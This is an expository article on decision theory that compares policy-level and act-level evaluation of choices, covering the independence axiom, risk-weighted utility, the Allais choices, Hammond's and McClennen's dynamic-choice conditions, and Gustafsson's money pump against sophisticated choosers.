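# Policy-level and act-level evaluation: which rationality axioms each keeps

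## The four axioms and the two ways to evaluate a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. On the standard view, expected utility theory, a rational agent can assign each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944, when they proved that an agent's preferences fit this pattern exactly when they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

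The axioms concern preferences at a single moment, but many choices come in sequences, with chance events in between. An agent can evaluate the choices in a sequence in two ways. It can wait until each choice comes up and rank the options by what can still happen from that point (act-level evaluation), or it can rank whole courses of action at the start and then carry out the best one (policy-level evaluation). In an ordinary sequence of this kind, an expected utility maximiser gets the same answer both ways. An agent that violates independence may not, and the dispute over whether such an agent is irrational is largely about which kind of evaluation it should use.

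### The axioms

The axioms apply to preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y means that it is indifferent between them, and X ≿ Y means that either X ≻ Y or X ∼ Y. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses XpY for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise, where X and Y may be lotteries themselves. The agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities, so it treats a 2/3 chance of a 1/2 chance of a prize as a 1/3 chance of the prize.

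*Completeness* requires that, for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. An investor comparing two similar portfolios can usually rank them or call them equal. The axiom is harder to accept when the options have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, where an agent might reasonably have no ranking at all.

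*Transitivity* requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who violates it. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

*Continuity* requires that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. That is, a gamble between the best and worst options is better than the middle option if the chance of the best is high enough, and worse than it if that chance is low enough. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but would not accept any risk of sudden death to get the second, violates continuity. Many people say they would never stake their life for $10, but the Encyclopedia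 entry points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

*Independence.* If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every lottery Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a traveller who would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok should also prefer a raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff to one with the same chance of Bangkok, provided that both tickets carry the same consolation prize. Since that prize is the same either way, it seems to give her no reason to favour either ticket. Theorists state independence in several strengths. This version and the other three axioms are together enough to yield expected utility theory.

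### What the theorem gives

The expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≿ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern representation theorem. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, because the function summarises preferences the agent already has. Philosophers disagree about whether the function also measures something real, such as strength of desire.

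We can derive the utility numbers from the traveller's preferences. Suppose she ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has to be at 3/4. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be at 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences. Utility is therefore unique only up to the choice of zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature with different zero points and units.

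Expected utility is also linear in probability. Raising the traveller's chance of going to Cardiff instead of Amsterdam by one percentage point is worth the same to her whether the chance goes from 0 to 1 per cent or from 99 to 100. This linearity comes from the Independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay defending agents that violate it, compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, because an agent without it can still rank every lottery consistently but need not rank them by expected utility.

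### An agent that violates independence

Gustafsson opens his discussion of independence with an example simple enough to carry through several different theories of choice. An agent chooses between two lotteries:

- A: $1M for sure.
- B: a 1/2 chance of $3M, otherwise nothing.

The agent prefers A, because it does not want to risk ending up with nothing. It then considers a second pair:

- A′: a 2/3 chance of $1M, otherwise nothing.
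- B′: a 1/3 chance of $3M, otherwise nothing.

Here it prefers B′. It may end up with nothing whichever it picks, and the prize in B′ is bigger.

The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 1/3 chance of nothing. A′ is a 2/3 chance of A, and B′ is a 2/3 chance of B, since 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. With p = 2/3 and Z = $0, the agent has A ≻ B but BpZ ≻ ApZ, which violates independence.

No utility function can produce both preferences by averaging. We can set u($0) = 0 because the zero point is arbitrary. Preferring A to B then requires u($1M) > ½u($3M). Preferring B′ to A′ requires ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), and multiplying both sides by 3/2 gives ½u($3M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first inequality.

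A slightly different formula does reproduce them. Let the value of a chance p of a prize x, and otherwise nothing, be

value = g(p)u(x), with g(p) = p/(2 − p),

and let u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($3M) = 2.75. The last column below gives the expected utilities for comparison.

| Lottery | Chance p | g(p) | Utility of prize | Value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1M for sure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
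| B: 1/2 chance of $3M | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2.75 | 0.917 | 1.375 |
| A′: 2/3 chance of $1M | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| B′: 1/3 chance of $3M | 1/3 | 1/5 | 2.75 | 0.55 | 0.917 |

An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose the $3M both times, so g alone causes the switch. The function is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, lies below p in between, and gets steeper as it rises. Raising the chance from 0 to 1 per cent adds about 0.005 to g, while raising it from 99 to 100 per cent adds about 0.020. Going from the first pair to the second cuts both chances by a third, but A loses half its value while B loses only 40 per cent. Any utility for $3M between 2.5 and 3, not just 2.75, gives the same two preferences.

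### Risk-weighted utility and the Allais choices

The formula is a special case of a more general rule that covers lotteries with several prizes. List the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Start from the utility of the worst, which the agent gets in any case, and add each step up the list, weighted by g of the chance of getting at least that far:

value = u(x₁) + g(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + g(chance of xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

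Suppose a lottery has a 1/4 chance of nothing, a 1/2 chance of $1M and a 1/4 chance of $3M. The chance of at least $1M is 3/4, and g(3/4) = 0.6. The chance of $3M is 1/4, and g(1/4) = 1/7. The step from nothing to $1M is worth 1, and the step from $1M to $3M is worth 1.75, so the lottery's value is 0.6 × 1 + 1/7 × 1.75 = 0.85. Every lottery gets a number this way, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. They are also continuous because g has no jumps, which leaves independence as the only one of the four axioms that they violate.

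Economists call such rules rank-dependent, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. John Quiggin proposed one in 1982, called anticipated utility, to describe how people choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the same mathematics as an account of how people may rationally choose, and calls it risk-weighted expected utility. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) treats the two as formally identical. Buchak calls g a risk function. If g curves upward, as it does here, the agent avoids risk. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a blog post on the theory, gives the square root of p as an example for an agent that seeks risk, and notes that g(p) = p reduces the rule to expected utility.

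Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that this is rational, and not just common. On her view, decision theory is about taking suitable means to one's ends. An agent has to judge how much it values each outcome and how likely each act is to bring it about, but these judgments do not settle what to do. The agent must also decide how far to favour a guarantee of something fairly good over a chance of something much better. Expected utility theorists think the one right answer is to go by the average, while Buchak thinks it is up to the agent. The agent in the example gives less weight to a benefit that it gets in only half the cases. This is not pessimism, because the agent still believes that B pays out half the time.

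The rule still respects stochastic dominance, as Easwaran explains. If one lottery offers at least as good a chance as another of reaching each level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some level, the agent prefers it. This makes it hard to find anything self-defeating in the agent's one-off choices, and critics have mostly looked for problems in sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), written by Buchak, the most widely discussed worry is that such agents will be inconsistent over time.

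The best-known preferences of this sort come from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published them in 1953. People choose first between $1M for sure and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5M, an 89% chance of $1M and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the sure million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1M and a 10% chance of $5M, and most take the $5M. The only change from the first choice to the second is that an 89% chance of $1M, common to both options, has become an 89% chance of nothing. No utility function fits both answers. The first requires 0.11u($1M) to be greater than 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. (Some philosophers reply that getting nothing after passing up a sure million is a worse outcome than plain nothing, and that independence survives once we describe the outcomes properly.)

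Buchak shows in the published version of *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014) that a risk function can produce the Allais choices only if g(0.11) − g(0.10) is less than 1 − g(0.99). For g(p) = p/(2 − p), these are about 0.006 and 0.020, so the condition holds. With this g, the choices also require the utility of $5M to be between about 1.11 and 1.38 times that of $1M. The agent in the running example assigns even $3M a utility of 2.75, so it would take the gamble in both of Allais's choices.

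The running example is also cleaner than the Allais case because it conflicts with independence directly. Gustafsson notes that the Allais choices contradict independence as stated above only if the agent also has a preference, one way or the other, between $1M for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5M.

### Decision trees, plans and policies

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem that unfolds in stages. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, and chance determines the branch at each chance node, with known probabilities. A plan says what the agent will do at every choice node it might reach, such as "if the coin lands heads, take X; if tails, take Y". The number of plans grows quickly. If a chance event has three possible results and the agent has two options after each, there are eight plans. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation. It is the equivalent of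 a plan when we describe the agent by what it observes.

Each plan, together with the chance events in the tree, yields a lottery over final outcomes. In policy-level evaluation, the agent compares plans by their lotteries ex ante, before any chance event has taken place. In act-level evaluation, it compares the options at a node when it gets there and ignores the branches it can no longer reach.

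The running example can be drawn as a small tree. It starts with a chance node, where the agent has a 1/3 chance of getting nothing, which ends the problem, and a 2/3 chance of reaching a choice node, where it can take A or B. There are only two plans, "take A if I get the choice" and "take B if I get the choice". The first gives a 2/3 chance of $1M and the second a 1/3 chance of $3M, so the plans amount to A′ and B′. Evaluated from the start, the plan to take B scores higher, 0.55 to 0.50. If the agent reaches the choice node, it no longer faces the 1/3 chance of nothing. It then chooses between a sure $1M and a 1/2 chance of $3M, and A scores higher, 1 to 0.917.

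The agent's utilities and risk function stay the same throughout. Ulysses, by contrast, has himself tied to the mast because he foresees that the sirens' song will change what he wants. The agent learns only that it got past the first chance node, which its plan already allowed for. The two evaluations disagree because one includes the branch on which the agent gets nothing and the other leaves it out.

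That branch makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser. Each plan is worth 2/3 of the expected utility of the option it selects, plus 1/3 of u($0). Multiplying the options' expected utilities by 2/3 and adding the same amount to each cannot change which is larger, so the best plan always selects the option that is best at the node. In the 1980s, the economist Peter Hammond reasoned in the opposite direction, deriving independence from conditions on how an agent moves through a tree.

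## How independence follows from choosing act by act

The philosopher Edward McClennen later broke Hammond's argument into three conditions, separability, dynamic consistency and plan reduction, which all sound like common sense about planning. Together they imply independence, so an agent that violates independence must violate at least one of them, and the dispute is over which one it may give up.

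### Three conditions on a decision tree

We can turn the running example into three closely related problems:

```
The outright choice
  choose ─┬─ A: $1M for sure
          └─ B: 1/2 chance of $3M, otherwise nothing

The staged tree
  chance ─┬─ 1/3 ── nothing
          └─ 2/3 ── choose ─┬─ A
                            └─ B

The up-front choice
  choose ─┬─ A′: 2/3 chance of $1M, otherwise nothing
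          └─ B′: 1/3 chance of $3M, otherwise nothing
```

The agent takes A in the outright choice and B′ in the up-front choice. The staged tree connects the two choices because its choice node offers A and B, and its plans "take A" and "take B" are equivalent to A′ and B′. *Time, Hope, and Independence* (Faria 2016) gives McClennen's formal versions of the conditions, which amount to the following.

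*Separability* is act-level evaluation stated as a condition on choice. It requires the agent to choose at any choice node as it would if the problem began there. The path to the node and the branches that chance has closed off make no difference. An agent that reaches the node in the staged tree has the same options ahead of it as in the outright choice, so it takes A.

*Dynamic consistency* requires the agent to carry out the plan it adopted. It does not determine which plan the agent should adopt. An agent satisfies the condition by planning to take A and then taking A at the node, or by planning to take B and then taking B.

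Under *plan reduction*, choosing among the plans in a tree is the same as choosing outright among the lotteries those plans produce. An agent that picks B′ in the up-front choice must therefore adopt the plan "take B" in the staged tree.

McClennen builds plan reduction out of two weaker conditions. One, simple reduction, covers problems where the agent makes a single choice at the start and chance does the rest. It lets the agent multiply the probabilities through. The other, normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, makes it irrelevant whether the agent settles its plan at the start or chooses node by node. (The normal form of a problem is a table of plans and their results, and the extensive form is the tree.)

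### The derivation

Now let A and B be any two lotteries with A ≻ B. Let C be any third lottery and p any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Consider a staged tree in which the agent reaches a choice between A and B with probability p and otherwise gets C.

1. Since A ≻ B, the agent would take A and reject B if that were the whole problem. By separability, it also takes A and rejects B at the node in the tree.
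2. By dynamic consistency, what it does at the node matches the plan it adopted. So it adopted "take A" and rejected "take B".
3. "Take A" produces the lottery ApC and "take B" produces BpC. By plan reduction, the agent would also take ApC and reject BpC in an outright choice. So ApC ≻ BpC, which is what independence requires.

The steps also work in reverse, and applying them to the agent in the running example leads to a conflict. The agent prefers B′ to A′, so plan reduction requires it to adopt the plan "take B". Dynamic consistency then requires it to take B at the node, and separability requires it to take B in the outright choice, where it actually prefers A by 1 to 0.917.

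Whether the agent runs into the conflict depends on how likely it is to reach the node. If we replace the 2/3 chance by p, "take A" is worth p/(2 − p) and "take B" is worth 2.75p/(4 − p), so "take A" is the better plan only when p is above 6/7. When p is below 6/7, the agent plans to take B but would choose A at the node. An agent that satisfies independence ranks the two plans the same way for every positive p.

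The argument also works without known probabilities. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson consider an agent that prefers g to f overall, but prefers f to g both if some event happens and if it doesn't. If the agent satisfies separability and plan reduction, it plans to choose g whether or not the event happens, then chooses f either way. So it always departs from its plan, whereas the agent in the running example does so only if it reaches the node.

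### What Hammond proved

Hammond's 1988 theorem starts from behaviour instead of preferences, using a rule that marks at least one option as acceptable at every choice node of every finite decision tree. His later review of the result, *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, puts two conditions on the rule. *Consequentialism* requires the agent to end up with the same chosen lotteries in any two trees that make the same lotteries available, whatever their shape. *Consistency* requires the agent to behave in the remaining part of a tree as it would if that part were a tree of its own. Hammond proves that behaviour meets both conditions exactly when it maximises a complete and transitive preference ordering that satisfies independence.

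So the theorem implies more than independence. It also rules out cyclic preferences, such as those of the coffee drinker who prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. Offered all three cups at once, she must find at least one acceptable, say the cup with one lump. Suppose instead that she first either takes two lumps or moves on to a choice between one and three. If she moves on, she takes three, because she prefers it to one. She can no longer end up with one lump, although the same cups were available, and this violates consequentialism. Whichever cup she accepts from the full set, we can build a similar tree in which she would turn it down.

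Completeness follows almost immediately, because the rule has to accept something from every pair. However, Grilo (2026) notes, in a summary of Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* with the same title, that an agent that found two options incomparable and picked one arbitrarily would behave just like an agent that found them equally good. The theorem therefore does not distinguish between the two agents.

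Hammond has to exclude chance branches with zero probability. Suppose an agent had no chance of reaching a choice between A and B. Planning to choose A and planning to choose B would then produce the same lottery, so consequentialism would make both plans acceptable. Consistency would require A and B to be acceptable in an outright choice between them too. Since A and B could be any two lotteries, the agent would have to be indifferent between all lotteries.

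Expected utility needs one more premise, that behaviour varies continuously with the probabilities. An agent that minimises its risk of death, and counts candy bars only to break ties, has a complete and transitive ordering and satisfies independence. It therefore meets Hammond's other conditions, but it violates continuity, so its preferences can't be represented by the expected value of any utility function.

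Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, keeps continuity separate in the same way. He calls preferences prerational if they can support behaviour that avoids predictably regrettable consequences in every finite tree. Prerational preferences must be complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but they need not be continuous. Predictable regret is regret over mistakes the agent could have spotted in advance, so it does not cover an agent that takes B and wins nothing through bad luck.

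### From a theorem to a choice of premise

McClennen's chapter on Hammond, *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), finds both parts of plan reduction in the consequentialist principle, because the principle makes the structure of the tree irrelevant. Hammond's consistency condition plays the role of separability. This can be confusing because many later writers use "consequentialism" to mean separability. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* later derives separability, dynamic consistency and reduction from a single consequentialist hypothesis, applied to both whole trees and their remaining parts.

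Hammond offered the theorem as a defence of expected utility, but someone who finds the Allais choices reasonable can accept the proof and reject one of its premises. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina rejects separability and argues that an agent can violate independence without being dynamically inconsistent. Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that Machina traces the supposed inconsistency to the assumption that an agent at a choice node treats the rest of the tree as a new tree. An agent that instead takes account of the risks it has already run can keep to its plan.

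McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, makes the more general point that the conditions behind independence are plausible but can conflict, and that the usual foundations of rational choice no longer hold once we weaken them. He also shows that none of the three conditions follows from the other two. An agent can therefore give up any one of them and keep the rest, and each option corresponds to a familiar way of choosing:

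| Way of choosing | Plan at the start | Act at the node | Condition dropped | Conditions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Take B | A | Dynamic consistency | Separability, plan reduction |
| Sophisticated | Take A | A | Plan reduction | Separability, dynamic consistency |
| Resolute | Take B | B | Separability | Dynamic consistency, plan reduction |

A naive agent, which some authors call myopic, plans to take B because B′ is the better lottery, then takes A because A is the better option at the node. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take A, so it rules out the plan to take B. A resolute agent plans to take B and does so.

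The sophisticated agent still multiplies probabilities in the ordinary way. It gives up the part of plan reduction called normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, because it would choose B if it could decide at the start, but when it has to choose at the node, it ends up with A′, worth 0.50, instead of B′, worth 0.55. The naive agent also ends up with A′. The two agents would behave differently only in a tree with an earlier choice, where the sophisticated agent's forecast of its later act could affect what it does first.

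Naive choice is discussed mostly for contrast, and the serious dispute is between sophisticated and resolute choice. Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophisticated choice. The theorem doesn't support either side, since it shows only that the agent cannot keep all three conditions.

### Two senses of dynamic consistency

Other authors fill in the table differently. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, says sophisticated agents may violate dynamic consistency. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, says these agents avoid violating it. The two authors agree about what the agent does but use "dynamic consistency" in different senses.

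Lotito's sense concerns behaviour, and the sophisticated agent satisfies it because it adopts a plan that it knows it will follow, and then follows it. Etchart-Vincent calls this property behavioural consistency. Her own sense is stronger and concerns preferences. It requires the agent to carry out the plan that it likes best at the start. Since nobody can observe which plan an agent likes best, she proposes comparing what the agent does in the tree with what it does in a matching tree where it has to make all its decisions before any chance event. In the running example, the sophisticated agent fails this test because it picks B in the matching tree and A in the original.

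In her version of the theorem, an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence, given a complete, transitive and continuous ordering, separability and the reduction of compound lotteries. "Reduction" here means only that the agent multiplies probabilities across the stages of a lottery. She includes the further assumption that it doesn't matter when the agent decides in her test for dynamic consistency, while McClennen includes it in plan reduction, so the sophisticated agent drops a different condition in each account.

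The difference matters for the objection that violating independence makes an agent dynamically inconsistent. An agent that violates independence but keeps separability and reduces compound lotteries is inconsistent in the preference sense, because in some decision trees it wants one thing at the start and another at a later node. If the agent is sophisticated, though, its behaviour is consistent, because it never abandons a plan. Critics who want to show that sophistication is irrational have to find something else wrong with it, such as a loss that the agent could have avoided.

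### Theories in which the timing of uncertainty matters

A sophisticated agent accepts the reduction of compound lotteries. It would like B′, but it cannot rely on itself to carry out the plan that produces B′. Some economists reject reduction because they think two plans with the same overall probabilities may not be equally good.

Uzi Segal distinguishes two principles that are often called independence. *Compound independence* applies to lotteries played in stages. If A ≻ B, then a chance p of going on to play A, and otherwise C, is better than the same chance of going on to play B, and otherwise C. *Mixture independence* is the same condition applied to the single-stage lotteries we get by multiplying the probabilities through. It follows from compound independence together with reduction, so an agent that rejects reduction can satisfy compound independence but violate mixture independence.

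The agent in the running example could do this without changing its utilities or its risk function, by evaluating the staged tree from the end backwards. B on its own scores 0.917, so "take B", which gives a 2/3 chance of B, scores g(2/3) × 0.917 = 0.458. "Take A" scores 0.50. The agent therefore prefers "take A" from the start and takes A at the node, although it still prefers B′ to A′ when each is a single draw. It also passes Etchart-Vincent's test, because her matching tree keeps the chance events in their original order. It would refuse an offer to bind it in advance to take B at the node, whereas the sophisticated agent would accept.

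In David Kreps and Evan Porteus's 1978 model, an agent can care about when it learns the outcome. For the later stage, it calculates the expected utility of what lies ahead, then transforms that number before averaging over the earlier chance event. If it squares the number, it prefers to find out early, because the average of the squares of two different numbers is greater than the square of their average. If it takes the square root instead, it prefers to find out late. Faria uses the model to represent hope as a preference for leaving a question open longer.

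Consider an agent that squares, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1M and 1.8 for $3M. If the draw for the $3M comes after the choice node, B has an expected utility of 0.9, against 1 for A, so the agent takes A. "Take A" is also the better plan, at 2/3 × 1² = 0.67 against 2/3 × 0.9² = 0.54. If A′ and B′ are single draws at the start, however, B′ is worth 1/3 × 1.8² = 1.08 and A′ is still worth 0.67, so the agent prefers B′. B′ offers the same chance of the same prize as "take B", but this agent values it twice as much because a single draw determines the outcome.

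This result depends on the difference in timing. If all four lotteries were single draws at the same stage, the agent would never prefer both A to B and B′ to A′, because the model satisfies independence within a single period, as Faria notes. The model therefore cannot explain the Allais choices in that case. Segal's approach can, because the agent can use a rule such as risk-weighted utility within each stage.

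Faria defends both approaches by arguing that an agent may reasonably care about the process as well as the prizes. Some people enjoy a series of gambles, and others would rather get it over with. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised that their theory did not allow for a taste for gambling. Experiments also find that people often value compound lotteries differently from their single-stage equivalents, though this is not evidence that they should. Faria accepts that reduction, which treats the two as equivalent, is more reasonable for someone who decides on behalf of others, such as a public official, whose own taste for suspense should not count.

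Bradley and Stefánsson give a different reason for rejecting reduction, which they find the least compelling of the conditions when the agent doesn't know all the probabilities. In their example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportion. Before any draw, a bet on red has a known 1/3 chance of winning. Once the agent learns that the ball drawn is not green, the chance of red could be anything from 1/3 to 1, depending on how many of the 60 are black. An agent that prefers known chances to unknown ones may therefore treat a bet it makes now differently from a plan to bet after it learns this.

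Etchart-Vincent points out that giving up reduction complicates calculations in decision trees, since the agent can no longer simply multiply the probabilities along each path. Economic models of saving and investment involve a similar trade-off. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) note that standard models cannot combine consistency over time, separate attitudes to time and to risk, and indifference to when risk resolves.

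The running example gives the agent no reason to care about stages. The agent knows all the probabilities, and we can suppose that the chance events happen within seconds of each other. If it cares only about how much money it might win and with what probability, it has no reason to value "take B" differently from B′. It can still drop plan reduction as the sophisticated agent does, by giving up a plan that it ranks highest but expects not to follow.

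## Sophisticated choice and the money pump against it

A sophisticated agent never departs from its plan, so nobody can profit by getting it to do so. It can still be money-pumped, paying for something it could have kept for free even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. Gustafsson uses that possibility to argue that rationality requires independence.

### Choosing without foresight

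A naive agent ranks the plans open to it, takes the first step of the best one, and ranks the remaining plans again at the next choice node. It does not consider whether it will carry out the plan it has started. Gustafsson reserves "myopic" for an even simpler agent, which treats each choice as if it were the only one it would make.

Two trades are enough to exploit the naive agent in the running example. *On The Independence Axiom* outlines the scheme, and the numbers here are ours. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for the plan "take A", worth 0.50, and each trade carries a fee that lowers its utility by 0.01 however things turn out. Before the first chance event, a trader offers to swap the ticket for one for "take B". That plan is worth 0.54 after the fee, so the agent accepts. If the agent gets past the chance event, the trader offers to change B back to A for a second fee. A is worth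 0.98 after both fees and B is worth 0.907 after one, so the agent accepts again. It now holds A, which it would have had without trading, and has paid two fees. If it doesn't get past the chance event, it wins nothing and has paid one fee. Either way, it would have been better off keeping its first ticket.

### Backward induction

A sophisticated agent starts at the end of the tree and works back. The procedure is called *backward induction*:

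1. Find a choice node with no other choice nodes after it, and work out which option the agent would pick there.
2. Replace the node with the lottery that this option yields.
3. Do the same in the smaller tree, and continue until only the first choice remains.

In the two-trade scheme, the agent foresees that it would accept the second trade. Accepting the first therefore leads to a 2/3 chance of $1M minus two fees and a 1/3 chance of losing one fee. This is worth 0.485, less than the 0.50 from keeping the ticket, so the agent declines the first trade and pays no fees.

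An expected utility maximiser loses nothing by choosing this way. Suppose a plan prescribes s₁ after the first possible result of a chance event, s₂ after the second, and so on, and the results have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Then

EU(plan) = p₁EU(s₁) + … + pₙEU(sₙ).

Each term depends only on what the agent does after one of the results, so the agent gets the largest total by maximising each term separately, as backward induction does. The same reasoning applies at every earlier node, so the procedure always finds a plan with the highest expected utility in the tree. In the staged tree, both methods lead the maximiser to "take B". Backward induction also takes less work, needing only three comparisons for the earlier tree with eight plans.

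All this assumes that the probabilities are the same whichever plan the agent adopts. If someone predicts the agent's choices and acts on the prediction, the probabilities may depend on the plan, and then even an expected utility maximiser can lose by choosing act by act.

Backward induction is less convenient for an agent that violates independence. An expected utility maximiser can replace a node with a single number and ignore the lottery behind it. The agent in the running example has to keep the whole lottery, because working from B's value alone would put a 2/3 chance of B at 0.458 instead of 0.55. The philosopher Rachael Briggs similarly objects that risk-weighted agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that such agents are still rational.

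Ties cause another difficulty. If $3M had a utility of 3 instead of 2.75, A and B would both be worth 1 at the node, but from the start "take B" would be worth 0.60 and "take A" 0.50. The agent will be indifferent at the node, but at the start it prefers to plan on B. Backward induction therefore needs a rule for ties to give a definite answer. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) meets the same problem in defining sophisticated choice for decisions about when to stop a process. There is one unique solution if the agent always waits when waiting is as good as stopping, and another if it always stops in those cases. An expected utility maximiser that is indifferent at a node is also indifferent beforehand, so it can break the tie either way.

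### The Independence Money Pump

Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump, which builds on Hammond's 1988 version, works against agents that do use foresight. This time the agent starts with the ticket for "take B", worth 0.55. It knows that if it gets past the chance event, a trader will offer to swap B for A for free. It can pay the trader now to withdraw that offer.

```
choose ─┬─ pay ───── chance ─┬─ 1/3 ── nothing, less the fee
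        │                    └─ 2/3 ── B, less the fee
        └─ refuse ── chance ─┬─ 1/3 ── nothing
                             └─ 2/3 ── choose ─┬─ A

└─ B
```

At the last node the agent would take A, which it values at 1, over the alternative, which it values at 0.917. Refusing to pay therefore leads to A′, worth 0.50. If the fee is again 0.01, paying leads to B′ minus the fee, worth 0.54, so the agent pays.

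The agent could have had B′ for free by refusing to pay and then refusing the swap. The same chance event decides what happens on both branches, so paying leaves the agent worse off by the fee in every case than refusing both offers would. The fee only removes an option that the agent was free to ignore.

The agent would accept any fee below 0.05. This limit depends on the agent's chance of reaching the last node. The limit peaks at about 0.06 when that chance is about a half, and falls to zero when the chance is 6/7, where the two plans tie. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would never pay the fee, because it would keep B at the last node.

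A naive agent would not pay either. It would plan to keep B, but then swap B for A and end up with A′, worth 0.50. The sophisticated agent gets 0.54, which is better by the agent's own initial ranking, even though it alone pays for something it could have kept.

*On The Independence Axiom* originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps, on the grounds that they never form a plan they will later abandon. In a 2026 exchange about the essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that this is not enough on the usual definition, because an agent that settles for a worse plan out of distrust of its later choices can still pay for what it could have kept. The essay's author agreed and added a note that sophisticated choice, which the essay had presented as a less elegant but workable alternative, is "really exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not". The original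 claim still holds for schemes like the two-trade one, which depend on the agent changing course. The correction does not affect the essay's main thesis, repeated in the sequel *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, that rejecting independence does not by itself make an agent inconsistent.

### What the argument assumes

The pump shows what a certain agent would do. To conclude that its preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs six premises:

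- *Separability.* Without this premise, the agent might keep B at the last node because it had planned to.
- *Backward induction.* The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at nodes it can reach without having chosen irrationally.
- *Room for a fee.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. Here the gap between 0.55 and 0.50 leaves the room. This is a different condition from the continuity axiom, which concerns probabilities.
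- *Unexploitability.* An agent that knows what choices it faces does not pay for what it could keep by walking away from every offer.
- *Possibility.* The agent could in principle face this tree, with all its plans available.
- *Preferential invulnerability.* If a set of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

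The last premise makes the likelihood of meeting such a trader irrelevant. Richard Pettigrew has objected that an agent may think such a meeting very unlikely. Gustafsson answers that someone's rationality should not depend on which situations they happen to encounter. The argument is therefore about the structure of the preferences and doesn't estimate how much an agent would lose by having them in practice.

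The restriction on backward induction answers an old objection. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) explain that the standard method assumes too much, because it requires an agent to trust its own future rationality even at nodes it could reach only by acting irrationally. They avoid this by using trees in which every choice that backward induction recommends is the agent's last. The Independence Money Pump is such a tree, since only chance events follow if the agent pays.

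We can then argue by contradiction. Suppose the agent could reach the last node without having chosen irrationally. It would still be rational there and would take A, and it could predict this at the start. But then refusing to pay would be irrational, because it would lead to 0.50 instead of 0.54. Since the agent can reach the last node only by refusing, the supposition is false. So refusing is irrational, and we can prove this without assuming that the agent would remain rational after a mistake.

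### Whether paying is a mistake

Defenders of the agent can point out that it never had a real chance to get B′ for free. At the start, it can decide whether to pay, but it cannot make its later self keep B, so paying is sensible. Gustafsson accepts that paying is reasonable but criticizes the agent's preferences, because they are the only reason it can't count on keeping B.

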